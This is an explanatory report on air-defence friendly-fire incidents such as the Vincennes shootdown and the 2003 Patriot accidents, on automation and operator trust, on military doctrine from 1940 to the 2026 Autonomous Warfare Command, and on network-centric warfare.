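
- **Its identity.** The Airbus was transmitting a Mode III signal, which civilian aircraft use. But an operator also picked up a Mode II signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from another aircraft at or near Bandar Abbas. The operator had set the IFF equipment to listen for replies from the distance of the airfield, and this setting did not follow the Airbus unless someone moved it by hand. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.
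- **Its altitude.** Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. An officer then reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. In fact it was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when Rogers gave the order, 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report. Three other members of the crew also believed that it was descending. Investigators could not reconcile this belief with the recorded data.

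Some wrong information reached Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour inside the corridor.

Crowe concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data, and added that nobody had advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. He also argued that the crew's errors probably did not decide the outcome, because without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe is right, the rules and the situation could have led to the shootdown even if the crew had read their screens correctly.

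But Crowe was not a neutral judge of his own service, and another captain reached a different decision about the same aircraft. David Carlson commanded the frigate *Sides*, which was less than 20 miles away and under Rogers's tactical command. He wrote in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that his crew saw the aircraft climbing and emitting no radar signals, and that he judged it not to be a threat. He also wrote that the *Vincennes* had seemed consistently aggressive in the month before. Both captains had the same rules, and Carlson had the less advanced ship. But Carlson, unlike Rogers, was not in a gunfight, so command culture cannot explain all of the difference between their decisions.

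The *Stark* and the *Vincennes* also illustrate a limit on what rules can do. A rule that encourages captains to fire sooner makes them less likely to lose their ship but more likely to shoot down an airliner, and a rule that encourages waiting does the reverse. Better equipment and training can reduce both risks at once because they help captains tell an airliner from an attacker.

### What the inquiries blamed and what changed

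The published findings sort roughly as follows.

| Inquiry | Design and equipment | Rules and procedures | Training and crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF board on the Tornado (Ministry of Defence) | Overly broad missile criteria; faulty transponder; missing communications equipment | Self-defence rules; flight routes; missing IFF codes; misleading instructions to aircrew | Teaching crews to fire early and trust the system |
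| Central Command on the Tornado (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*) | Faulty transponder | Crew followed them | No fault reported |
| Central Command on the F/A-18 (NBC News) | No explanation of the misidentification published | Crews violated launch procedures | No details published |
| Defense Science Board on the Patriot in 2003 | Poor IFF; weak links between systems; unsuitable displays and software | Largely automatic operation | Teaching crews to trust the software |
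| Official investigation of the *Vincennes* (Department of Defense) | Displays that made key data hard to pick out | Informal process for designating targets | Misread altitude; important reports left unconfirmed |

Commanders changed the rules first because they could do so by order, while equipment took longer to change. After the *Vincennes* incident, Crowe recommended that the ship's large screens show whether a contact was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and introduce psychological testing for Aegis operators. After the loss of the Tornado, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

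The Army eventually gave the Patriot a control called Weapon Safe, which built the improvised order of March 2003 into the system. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that the control works like putting the launchers on standby but without the drawbacks, because an operator has to consent explicitly to each engagement.

Training changed least. The Army added scenarios resembling the 2003 accidents and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient.

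### Undisciplined automation

Hawley traces these problems to well before 2003. He uses the term "undisciplined automation" for cases where designers automate functions, and users adopt them, without enough regard for the effect on human performance. Operators are then left with whatever the machine can't handle. He writes that the Patriot's designers and testers paid little attention to what those leftover tasks were or whether people could do them.

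An engineer from the Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard would have operated in a nearly empty sky during a nuclear war. The Patriot operates lower down, where aircraft and missiles are easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, crews were under official guidance not to use automatic mode.

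This changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because semi-automatic engagements were too slow. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army trust the system too much. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. The system had included automatic mode from the start, so using it more widely was a change of doctrine, although the arrival of ballistic missiles gave the Army a good reason for it.

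Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem in software, and crews did not learn about it in training. Everyone assumed operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested that assumption. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the crews' training for "rote drills". A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the operators' work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

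Hawley had warned about such problems in a 1992 working paper. A warrant officer who had helped investigate the 2003 accidents told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". This makes Hawley's explanation more credible than one devised afterwards, though a warning that operators will trust a machine too much isn't enough to predict when or how often it will shoot down an aircraft.

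Hawley writes a lot about culture and training, which supports the view that doctrine matters most. But his causal chain starts with designers, and much of his evidence supports the opposing view that faulty classification and poor interfaces made the crews likely to fail. The automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. A soldier who sees a single label and has ten seconds to act may have no way to discover that the label is wrong. Hawley writes that people are very poor at supervising automation, and that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for such a job. If no realistic amount of training is enough, the remedy must mostly be to change the machine or restrict its use.

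In its next major test, in 2006, the Army tried new Patriot software and a new type of command post, both intended partly to prevent fratricide. According to Hawley, simulated fratricides and the conditions that cause them were still far too frequent. However, the test unit's training had also gone badly, so the result could reflect the crew, the software or both.

### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

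*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) contrasts the Patriot crews of 2003 with Navy Aegis crews. Aegis can also fire automatically, but its crews put great effort into deciding when it should, writing doctrine statements for different situations and rehearsing them. Scharre writes that the Navy treats automation as a way to carry out the captain's intentions, whereas the Army had taught its soldiers to trust the machine.

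In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, says that the standard peacetime practice is to require an operator's permission before Aegis fires and to disable the missile launchers with a key-operated switch. She thinks this may be too cautious. Her paper opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea in which supersonic missiles hit a destroyer less than five seconds after its crew sounds the alarm.

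To explain why some organisations manage such risks better, Hawley contrasts Patriot units with what researchers call high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where crews stay wary even when nothing seems wrong. He does not think Patriot units met this standard in 2003 or 2017.

The contrast between the two services is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship, and so was the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. The two systems also had different jobs. Patriot crews in 2003 were waiting for ballistic missiles, which leave less time to respond than most threats to a ship, so the Army had more reason to use automatic mode. Nobody has published a comparison of how often each kind of crew makes mistakes in similar conditions.

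Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international relations, doubt that good crews are enough. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they examined 28 air-defence systems and several accidents, including the three described here. They argue that an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around it, and have the time and ability to question those selections. They find that operators have become less able to do these things as militaries have automated more of the work, even when operators still formally approve each shot. Bode and Watts also warn that this reduced control has become normal through practice, without governments openly agreeing to it.

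This describes the Patriot in 2003 well but fits the *Vincennes* less closely, because the ship's equipment recorded the correct altitude and a person reported the wrong one. Since Bode and Watts rely heavily on accidents, their study cannot show whether crews with less automation would have shot down fewer aircraft by mistake, and such crews might also have missed more missiles.

### Kuwait, March 2026

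People also shoot down friendly aircraft when no automatic mode is involved, and this may have happened during the war with Iran in 2026. CENTCOM announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. It happened on the morning of 2 March, local time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

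The phrase "air defences" suggested a ground-based system to many people, and Central Command did not specify what had fired. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The *Journal* cited three people familiar with initial reports. Air Data News wrote that both the *Journal* and *Air & Space Forces Magazine* indicated that a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles, one for each F-15E.

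The defence news site TWZ thought the damage to one of the aircraft was consistent with an air-to-air attack, but could not confirm the report. Janes also described the report as uncorroborated. In December, the Associated Press story *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributed the losses only to Kuwaiti air defences.

These reports give no sign that autonomy played a part. If the *Journal*'s sources are right, a pilot chose the targets and fired at them, which would make the missiles semi-autonomous at most. If a ground battery was responsible instead, investigators would need to establish its firing mode and what its crew saw to determine whether automation contributed.

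## What did the revolution in military affairs show about technology and doctrine?

Military planners have long asked how much of a new weapon's effect comes from the machine and how much from the way an army trains and reorganises to use it. Air-defence accidents raise much the same question, but about one crew over a few minutes rather than whole armies over decades. Since the 1990s, much of this argument has been about the "revolution in military affairs", a phrase that American officials borrowed from the Soviet armed forces.

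### From the Soviet General Staff to the Pentagon

In the 1970s the United States was developing precision-guided weapons, long-range sensors and computers to connect them, but Soviet officers wrote more about the likely consequences than Americans did. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study by the think tank CSBA, dates the Soviet discussion to the mid-1970s. *Signs of a Revolution*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, credits Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov of the Soviet General Staff with inventing the phrase "revolution in military affairs" in 1982.

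Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American military power with that of rivals over the long term. He asked an Army officer on his staff to work out whether the Soviet theorists were right. The assessment circulated in July 1992, and CSBA published it ten years later as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002). It explains that the Soviets expected a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network that would find targets throughout an enemy's territory and hit them quickly. They thought automated detection and engagement would become more valuable and that robotics would matter in a later stage.

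Krepinevich agreed that a major change had begun, but argued that technology alone could not complete it. He defined a military-technical revolution as requiring new technology, weapons that use it, new ideas about how to fight, and new organisations to carry out those ideas. Officials later changed the name to "revolution in military affairs" because some readers kept equating the revolution with its technology. Two naval officers in Marshall's office, FitzSimonds and van Tol, presented the idea to a wider military readership and urged junior officers in particular to write about it.

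The thesis is partly true by definition, because if a revolution has to include new doctrine, no weapon can cause one alone. Krepinevich's historical examples give it empirical content. The American and Japanese navies both reorganised around aircraft carriers between the world wars, so neither gained the kind of dominance that Germany had on land from 1939 to 1942 against opponents who had adapted less. Nuclear weapons fit the thesis less well, because nearly everyone saw at once that they had changed war, although armed forces still needed 10 to 15 years to develop both the weapons and a doctrine for them.

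### France and Germany in 1940

The fall of France is the standard example, and it is fairly close to a comparison of similar machines under different orders. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, counts 2,439 German tanks on 10 May 1940 against 4,204 French, British, Belgian and Dutch ones. About 1,500 of the German tanks were light, with only machine guns or a 20-millimetre cannon. The French Char B1 bis had armour up to 60 millimetres thick. At the village of Stonne on 16 May, one of them destroyed 13 German tanks and came back with about 140 marks from shells that had failed to pierce its armour.

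Germany put its tanks into ten armoured divisions, each with its own motorised infantry, artillery and engineers. France also had a few armoured divisions, but it spread more than a thousand tanks among its infantry in separate battalions. French doctrine was "methodical battle", in which senior commanders moved units forward in planned stages under artillery cover. German officers learned mission command, in which a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how.

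The difference showed at Sedan, where German infantry crossed the Meuse on 13 May. That evening a French tank battalion and an infantry regiment were available to counterattack, but their commander waited for orders and they set off only the next morning. By then German tanks were also crossing the river. A week later the Germans reached the Channel.

The design of French tanks also limited how they could be used. In most of them the commander sat alone in the turret and had to load, aim and fire the gun while directing the crew. Most had no radio, whereas nearly all German tanks had at least a receiver. A French officer who wanted to fight the German way in May 1940 would have struggled to do so with these tanks. The French army had chosen them in the 1930s, partly because a tank that advances beside infantry on a timetable has little need for a radio. French doctrine had therefore shaped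 the equipment years earlier, and by 1940 commanders could not remove the equipment's limits by issuing new orders.

Frieser also doubts that Germany had a blitzkrieg doctrine. Senior German commanders were nervous about the speed of the advance. On 17 May General Heinz Guderian's superior ordered him to halt. Guderian offered to resign, then obtained permission for a "reconnaissance in force" and used it to keep advancing. On this account, command culture was decisive, because officers expected to act on their own judgement and to go unpunished if they won. German manuals did teach initiative, so written doctrine also contributed.

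The comparison is imperfect, however, because the Germans also had the stronger air force, and France had sent its best mobile reserve towards the Netherlands just before the main attack came through the Ardennes. If that reserve had been behind Sedan, historians might now describe the German habit of advancing beyond their orders as reckless.

### The battle of 73 Easting

The 1991 Gulf War persuaded many people in Washington that the revolution had arrived. A coalition of 795,000 troops defeated an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lost 240 of its own, fewer than one in 3,000. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) argued that both usual explanations, superior American technology and Iraqi incompetence, were wrong if taken separately.

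His main case is the Battle of 73 Easting, fought in the Iraqi desert on 26 February 1991. Three American cavalry troops ran into a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard during a sandstorm. They destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost two, one to Iraqi fire and the other apparently to friendly fire.

The American tanks' thermal sights, which could see through the sand, probably don't explain the result on their own. US Marines with 1960s tanks that lacked those sights also fought Iraqi armoured units, and they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in California, units with the modern American tank almost always lost to a skilled opposing force simulating Soviet-designed T-72s, the type the Republican Guard used.

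The Iraqis had made serious mistakes. They piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand stopped no shells and made each position visible from thousands of metres away. Their forward posts failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, many crews seem to have mistaken the first explosions for an air raid and run to shelters, leaving their tanks empty.

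The Institute for Defense Analyses and the Army had rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation, so Biddle could change one condition at a time.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | Simulated US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | No warning, poor positions | 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
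| No thermal sights | No warning, poor positions | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | No warning, poor positions | 40 |
| Same technology, but a strung-out US formation | No warning, poor positions | More than 25 |

In this study, correcting both Iraqi mistakes raised American losses from 2 to almost 50, and removing both American technologies raised them from 2 to 40. These increases are too similar to show that skill matters more than technology, though people sometimes cite the study as proof of that. Biddle concludes that the two interact. A thermal sight helps a lot against a tank on the surface but very little against one hidden below ground. As with the errors of the Harpy-like munition, no fixed share of the result can be attributed to either skill or technology.

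The simulation also suggests that partial improvement can make almost no difference. An Iraqi commander who fixed only one of the two mistakes would still have lost the whole brigade and destroyed a handful of vehicles at most. But the simulation covered one battle on flat, mostly featureless ground, and fixing one mistake might have helped more in a different battle.

In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle makes a broader claim, closer to the strong form of the argument for doctrine. He argues that the most successful armies since 1918 have used cover, dispersion and close cooperation between infantry, tanks and artillery, and that numbers and technology predict results poorly unless one also knows how each side used its forces.

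### Transformation and Iraq

Biddle had warned against paying for new weapons by cutting training, but events in the 1990s encouraged the opposite view. Malkasian writes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened the belief that the United States could achieve its aims largely through air power, even though large local forces had fought on the ground in both.

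Donald Rumsfeld, Secretary of Defense from 2001 to 2006, made "transformation" the Pentagon's official programme. He wanted smaller and faster forces that relied on precision weapons, special forces and the shared data of network-centric warfare. In Afghanistan in 2001, a few hundred Americans with radios and laser designators helped local militias overthrow the Taliban. In 2003, an American force far smaller than the one that fought Iraq in 1991 took Baghdad in three weeks.

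Then the insurgency began. The new systems were good at finding tanks, but the insurgents wore civilian clothes and buried bombs beside roads. The Army had largely neglected counterinsurgency since Vietnam and didn't publish a full new manual on it until December 2006. In 2007 it sent about 30,000 more troops and moved many of them into small posts among the population, and violence fell sharply.

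A new doctrine used with the old weapons does not fully explain this success, because reinforcements arrived at the same time, Sunni tribes had begun to change sides, and the Pentagon was buying thousands of vehicles with hulls that deflected blasts. Biddle, with Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro, concluded in 2012 that neither the reinforced campaign nor the tribes' change of sides would have been enough without the other.

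Krepinevich had always said that technology needed new doctrine, and the Iraq war did not prove him wrong. Transformation did come with a doctrine, but it was one for defeating a regular army quickly, and it fitted the first three weeks of the war much better than the years that followed.

### Where doctrine comes from

Between the world wars, France, Germany and Britain all had tanks, aircraft and radios, but they wrote very different doctrines. This is evidence against the view, suggested by Americans for Responsible Innovation, that doctrine mostly follows whatever a force has bought. If that view were right, doctrine would be a weak control on weapons.

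The political scientist Barry Posen studied all three countries in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). He argues that armed forces rarely change their doctrine on their own, because large organisations prefer routine, and that untested technology seldom prompts them to. Change comes when a foreign threat frightens civilian leaders into intervening, often with help from a dissenting officer. His best example is Britain's Fighter Command. The RAF preferred bombers, but in the late 1930s ministers insisted on more fighters, which worked with radar to defend the country in 1940.

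Stephen Rosen, who had worked for Marshall, disagrees in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He points out that RAF officers had been developing air defence long before the ministers stepped in. In his account, peacetime change begins when respected senior officers have a new idea of how to win and create a promotion path for younger officers who practise it. The US Navy got its carrier force this way, after Admiral William Moffett made sure aviators could rise to command. Dissenters outside the hierarchy achieve little because their followers are not promoted.

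Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) complicates both accounts. French politicians cut military service to one year in 1928 because they distrusted a professional army. French officers believed that such briefly trained conscripts could manage only a slow, tightly controlled battle, so they wrote their doctrine for that kind of battle. Civilians therefore shaped French doctrine, but they didn't intend the result, and it didn't help them in 1940.

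These accounts agree that technology does not dictate doctrine, which makes doctrine a more plausible control on weapons. They differ on how quickly anyone could use it for that purpose. A determined minister could change how a force uses autonomous weapons within a few years if Posen is right, but the change could take a generation if Rosen is. The software, meanwhile, might change every few weeks. Rosen's evidence also comes from services that had a strong reason to change because they wanted to win. Officers who specialise in deciding when a weapon should stay switched off may not have the promotion path that innovators in those services had.

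### Winning and restraint

All this evidence measures success by territory taken, vehicles destroyed and losses avoided. It supports the view that doctrine strongly affects how well weapons work, but it does not show that doctrine keeps them from hitting the wrong people. The German army of 1940 was extremely effective, and during the same campaign its soldiers murdered up to 3,000 Black French prisoners, according to the historian Raffael Scheck. The independence that let officers exploit a gap in the French line did not prevent these murders.

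There were no towns at 73 Easting, so we can't learn from that battle whether the American crews would have spared civilians. Their thermal sights may have made friendly fire more likely, because crews could detect vehicles at ranges where they had difficulty telling whose they were. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action in the Gulf War.

Restraint sometimes helps a force win. The 2006 counterinsurgency manual taught that killing civilians creates new insurgents, so even an officer who cared only about winning had a reason to hold fire. That reason is much weaker in a war between regular armies, where a commander may gain by widening a drone's search area and lose little militarily if the drone hits a farmer's truck.

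### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters for autonomous weapons. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a type of headquarters that directs forces from several services. Hegseth had earlier proposed a smaller command under an existing one, as MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* reported. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already written a four-star robot-warfare command into its defence bill in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

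Hegseth's speech sounded much like the 1992 assessment. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that autonomy and robotics have "enormous implications for equipment, doctrine, organization" and old assumptions about war. He also promised new military job categories and career paths, which is roughly what Rosen would recommend. But most of his promises concerned procurement. He wanted to combine it with operations, move money and decisions closer to front-line units, and let soldiers and engineers improve equipment together in quick cycles. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that he wants this because he believes the purchasing system cannot keep up with changes on the battlefield.

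A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Hegseth named it after the English victory of 1415, which he attributed to a new technology, the longbow. English archers had already used the longbow to beat a French army at Crécy in 1346. The archers at Agincourt had also trained for years, and they shot from behind sharpened stakes at men struggling through mud. The example fits Krepinevich's thesis better than Hegseth's. It also shows that an army can win without showing restraint, because Henry V ordered his men to kill many of their prisoners during the battle.

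The team's leaders are Owen West, a former Marine who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. On 30 November they sent senior officials a one-page memo, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It set these dates:

- **4 December 2026:** guidance to the armed forces, and directions to the services on robotics careers.
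- **31 December 2026:** talks with Congress about the command's legal powers.
- **7 January 2027:** nomination of a commander.
- **1 October 2027:** initial operational capability.

Their announced mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The command should also deliver "persistent combat power" and win "the cost exchange" by forcing an enemy to spend more on stopping drones than the drones cost. The statement does not mention doctrine, training or limits on the use of force. The phrase "operationalize adaptation" might include doctrine, but a reader would have to infer that.

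Despite the omission, the command will still operate within limits, because Directive 3000.09 and the rules of engagement apply whether or not a new headquarters repeats them. Mission statements are short, but officers learn from them what their superiors will judge them on.

The powers West and Strasiser want from Congress may matter more than the wording. They seek "acquisition and service-like authorities", and wrote that the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The closest precedent is probably US Special Operations Command, which Congress gave such authorities in the 1980s. That law covers buying equipment and preparing budgets, but also developing doctrine, training troops and monitoring officers' promotions. If Congress copied all of it, the new command could write the doctrine for autonomous weapons and help decide which officers advance. If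 it received only the purchasing powers, the services would still write the doctrine, perhaps for weapons they had not chosen.

Each service will also set up a component of the new command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Army ordered a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. But Myers (2026) writes in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds depend on a budget bill that may not pass.

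Some people in the Army would have set different priorities. The introduction to the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at West Point six months before Hegseth's speech, warns that "technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability" and that autonomy without accountability erodes trust. West and Strasiser wrote in an open letter, summarised in *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". Yet they plan to measure success by how quickly troops get a solution to an operational problem that they can use on the battlefield. A drone delivered in six weeks could score well on that measure even if it attacked the wrong vehicles.

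## What did network-centric warfare change about who decides?

Rumsfeld's transformation programme relied on shared data because of a doctrine called network-centric warfare. Arthur Cebrowski, a vice admiral, and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Joint Staff, made it famous through *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), an article in *Proceedings*. They argued that a force's strength lay less in its individual ships, aircraft and tanks than in the links between them. They took much of the argument from business. Wal-Mart's tills sent sales data straight to suppliers, who restocked the shelves without waiting for head office to place an order, and the two men thought combat units could work similarly.

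Hammes, a Marine colonel, complained in the same magazine, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, that the article used business studies to predict total dominance on the battlefield. An obvious weakness of the analogy is that Wal-Mart's suppliers want its data to be right, while an enemy tries to hide, jam and deceive.

### From shared data to self-synchronisation

A 2001 Pentagon report to Congress, summarised by AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, sets out the theory. In this theory, better networks lead units to share more information, which improves the information and gives the units a common awareness of their surroundings. They can then coordinate among themselves and act sooner, which greatly increases their effectiveness.

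Advocates call this coordination "self-synchronisation". Alberts, Garstka and Stein (1999), in a book also titled *Network Centric Warfare*, list what it needs: two or more well-networked units, shared awareness, a "rule set", and some way for the units to help each other. In one of their examples, if sensors report how much fuel each tank has left and everyone has agreed on a rule for when to refuel, a supply unit can send fuel before the tank crews ask for it.

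In self-synchronisation, the rule set replaces the order. Mission command leaves subordinates to use their own judgement, whereas here somebody has decided in advance what units should do in various situations, and the units use shared awareness to recognise which situation they are in. This is harmless enough when the rule concerns fuel, but a rule about when to fire is much closer to an Aegis doctrine statement.

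Cebrowski thought large military operations worked best when people organised them from the bottom up, and in Route Fifty's *Cebrowski makes call for bottom-up IT* (1998) he criticised commanders for tending to synchronise everything from the top. *Power to the Edge* (2003), which Pentagon research director David Alberts wrote with Richard Hayes, went further and argued for moving the right to decide towards the people in contact with the enemy. Smith notes in *Network Centric Warfare, Command, and the Nature of War*, a critical study for the Australian Army, that some theorists expected forces to stop needing a single commander.

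Alberts, Garstka and Stein illustrate the value of sharing with some simple probability. If each source has a 5% chance of holding a fact that a planner needs, the chance that at least one of n sources has it is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 5% for one source, 40% for ten and 72% for twenty-five. The formula assumes that the sources are independent, but twenty-five headquarters watching the same drone video amount to roughly one source. If an analyst has mislabelled a truck in that video, the network will spread the mistake to all of them.

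Alberts, Garstka and Stein warned that networking a force without changing its doctrine, organisation and training could even make it worse at fighting. They also denied that networks must lead to centralised control, in answer to critics who already feared this in the 1990s.

One of their own examples doesn't fit either side of that argument, because it moved a decision to software rather than up to the admiral or down to the ship's captain. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability combines the radar data of several ships and aircraft. In one mode, an air-defence commander uses the combined picture to decide which ship should fire at which target. Because the commander may not have time to make all these decisions, engineers added another mode in which software matches weapons to targets automatically.

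### Fighter pilots with and without Link 16

The best evidence for the theory comes from mock air combat. In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the US Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot what the other aircraft in the network have detected. The pilots flew more than 12,000 training sorties, in fights ranging from two against two to eight against sixteen. Radar aircraft guided the F-15s in every case, and their opponents had only voice radio throughout. Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues (2005), in RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study*, report the number of enemy aircraft "shot down" for each F-15 lost:

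| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 to 1 | 8.11 to 1 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 to 1 | 9.40 to 1 | 2.6 times |

A controller can pass on about three aircraft positions every ten seconds by voice. A position more than ten seconds old is nearly useless, because a jet has moved too far. A fight between four F-15s and four enemies, with one radar aircraft, involves nine aircraft, so reading out every position once would take about 30 seconds, and most of the list would be out of date by the end. Link 16 can carry 128 such reports a second, and it draws them on a screen, so pilots don't have to build the picture in their heads.

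The Link 16 data network clearly moved decisions down the hierarchy in air combat, though only by one step and among highly trained people. Under the older doctrine, a wingman spent nearly all his time gathering information and guarding the flight leader. With Link 16, he could choose and attack targets himself. Pilots also set ambushes, in which one F-15 chased an enemy towards other F-15s waiting with their radars off.

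The kill ratios are solid, but the explanation for them is less certain. Gonzales and colleagues had no measurements of pilots' awareness or decisions, so they relied on a model, formal interviews with two pilots and discussions with four others. The pilots with Link 16 also used new tactics, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data link from that of the doctrine that developed around it. The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which Cebrowski ran from 2001, paid for the study, and Garstka was the project monitor. AFCEA reports a separate, similar result in which British pilots with Link 16 beat voice-only American F-15Cs by about four to one.

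### Iraq in 2003

Ground combat was a harder test. On 2 April 2003 Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion captured Objective Peach, a bridge over the Euphrates about 30 kilometres from Baghdad. He had about 1,000 soldiers and 30 tanks. He learned from an intercepted message that one Iraqi brigade was coming. At three the next morning, three brigades attacked with 5,000 to 10,000 soldiers. "We got nothing until they slammed into us," he told MIT Technology Review, in *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004). His battalion still won, because of its better training, weapons and air support, and because of Iraqi incompetence.

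The information often existed but did not reach the front. American headquarters in Qatar and Kuwait had 42 times the bandwidth of their predecessors in 1991 and sometimes received more data than they could process. Front-line units depended on microwave relays that worked only when the units were stationary, and the army was moving north quickly. One brigade's intelligence staff would stop, raise an antenna and try to download data, but their computers would lock up for ten hours or more. In three cases the enemy attacked vehicles that had stopped to receive intelligence. Walter Perry, a RAND researcher who studied the campaign, described a "digital divide" between divisions and higher headquarters, which had an adequate view of the battlefield, and the units below them, whose view was terrible. In its after-action report, reposted by StrategyPage, the 3rd Infantry Division asked for a network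 that would work on the move.

The Army War College reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same campaign. In *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, Tisserand (2006) drew on interviews and a survey of 539 officers, and found that the evidence "largely validated" the idea that networks had made the force more effective. He even presents Objective Peach as a case of self-synchronisation. He writes that Blue Force Tracker, a satellite system that showed the positions of friendly vehicles, helped Marcone switch to a defensive position in time to defeat the counterattack.

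Both accounts could be right, because one is mostly about friendly forces and the other is mostly about the enemy. A commander who knows where his own tanks are can rearrange them quickly, even if he doesn't know which enemy forces are coming. Garstka admitted to AFCEA that the locations of enemy forces were unclear, and attributed this to the use of separate networks for tracking friendly and enemy forces. However, the War College's evidence is weaker than the Link 16 results, because its study had no similar division without the new equipment for comparison. The Office of Force Transformation had commissioned this study too.

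Knowing where friendly forces are can also cause new mistakes. Tisserand describes a 2004 exercise in which pilots attacked friendly vehicles more often after the Army fitted more of its simulated vehicles with trackers. The pilots could see the tracked vehicles on their displays and assumed anything nearby without a tracker was the enemy. Patriot crews had made much the same assumption about the Tornado a year earlier, when its transponder was silent.

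Supporters of the doctrine blamed the trouble in Iraq on the old hierarchy. Sensor data went up to headquarters, officers there interpreted it, and orders came back down, so one broken link could cut off everyone below it. John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School preferred the example of Afghanistan in late 2001. An American pilot noticed flashes in the mountains at night and radioed a soldier who ran a web page for the special forces teams. One team went to look, identified a Taliban convoy and asked whether any bombers were near. A Navy aircraft bombed the convoy within minutes. No general took part. However, this was one success recounted by an enthusiast, and it depended on a team being close enough to check the flashes.

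### Generals and single shots

The digital divide in Iraq also gave generals a good reason to make decisions that the theory had assigned to captains, because headquarters could see the battle and the front could not. Drone video made this easier, because a headquarters thousands of miles away can watch the same pictures as the crew.

Peter Singer, a scholar of military technology, gave the best-known example in *Tactical Generals* (2009). A four-star general proudly told him about spending two hours watching live video of a compound that two insurgent leaders had entered. The general satisfied himself that the compound was a legitimate target, ordered the strike, and chose the size of the bomb. Singer worried that generals who do captains' work neglect their own, and that captains never learn to make decisions themselves if they always wait for a general's approval.

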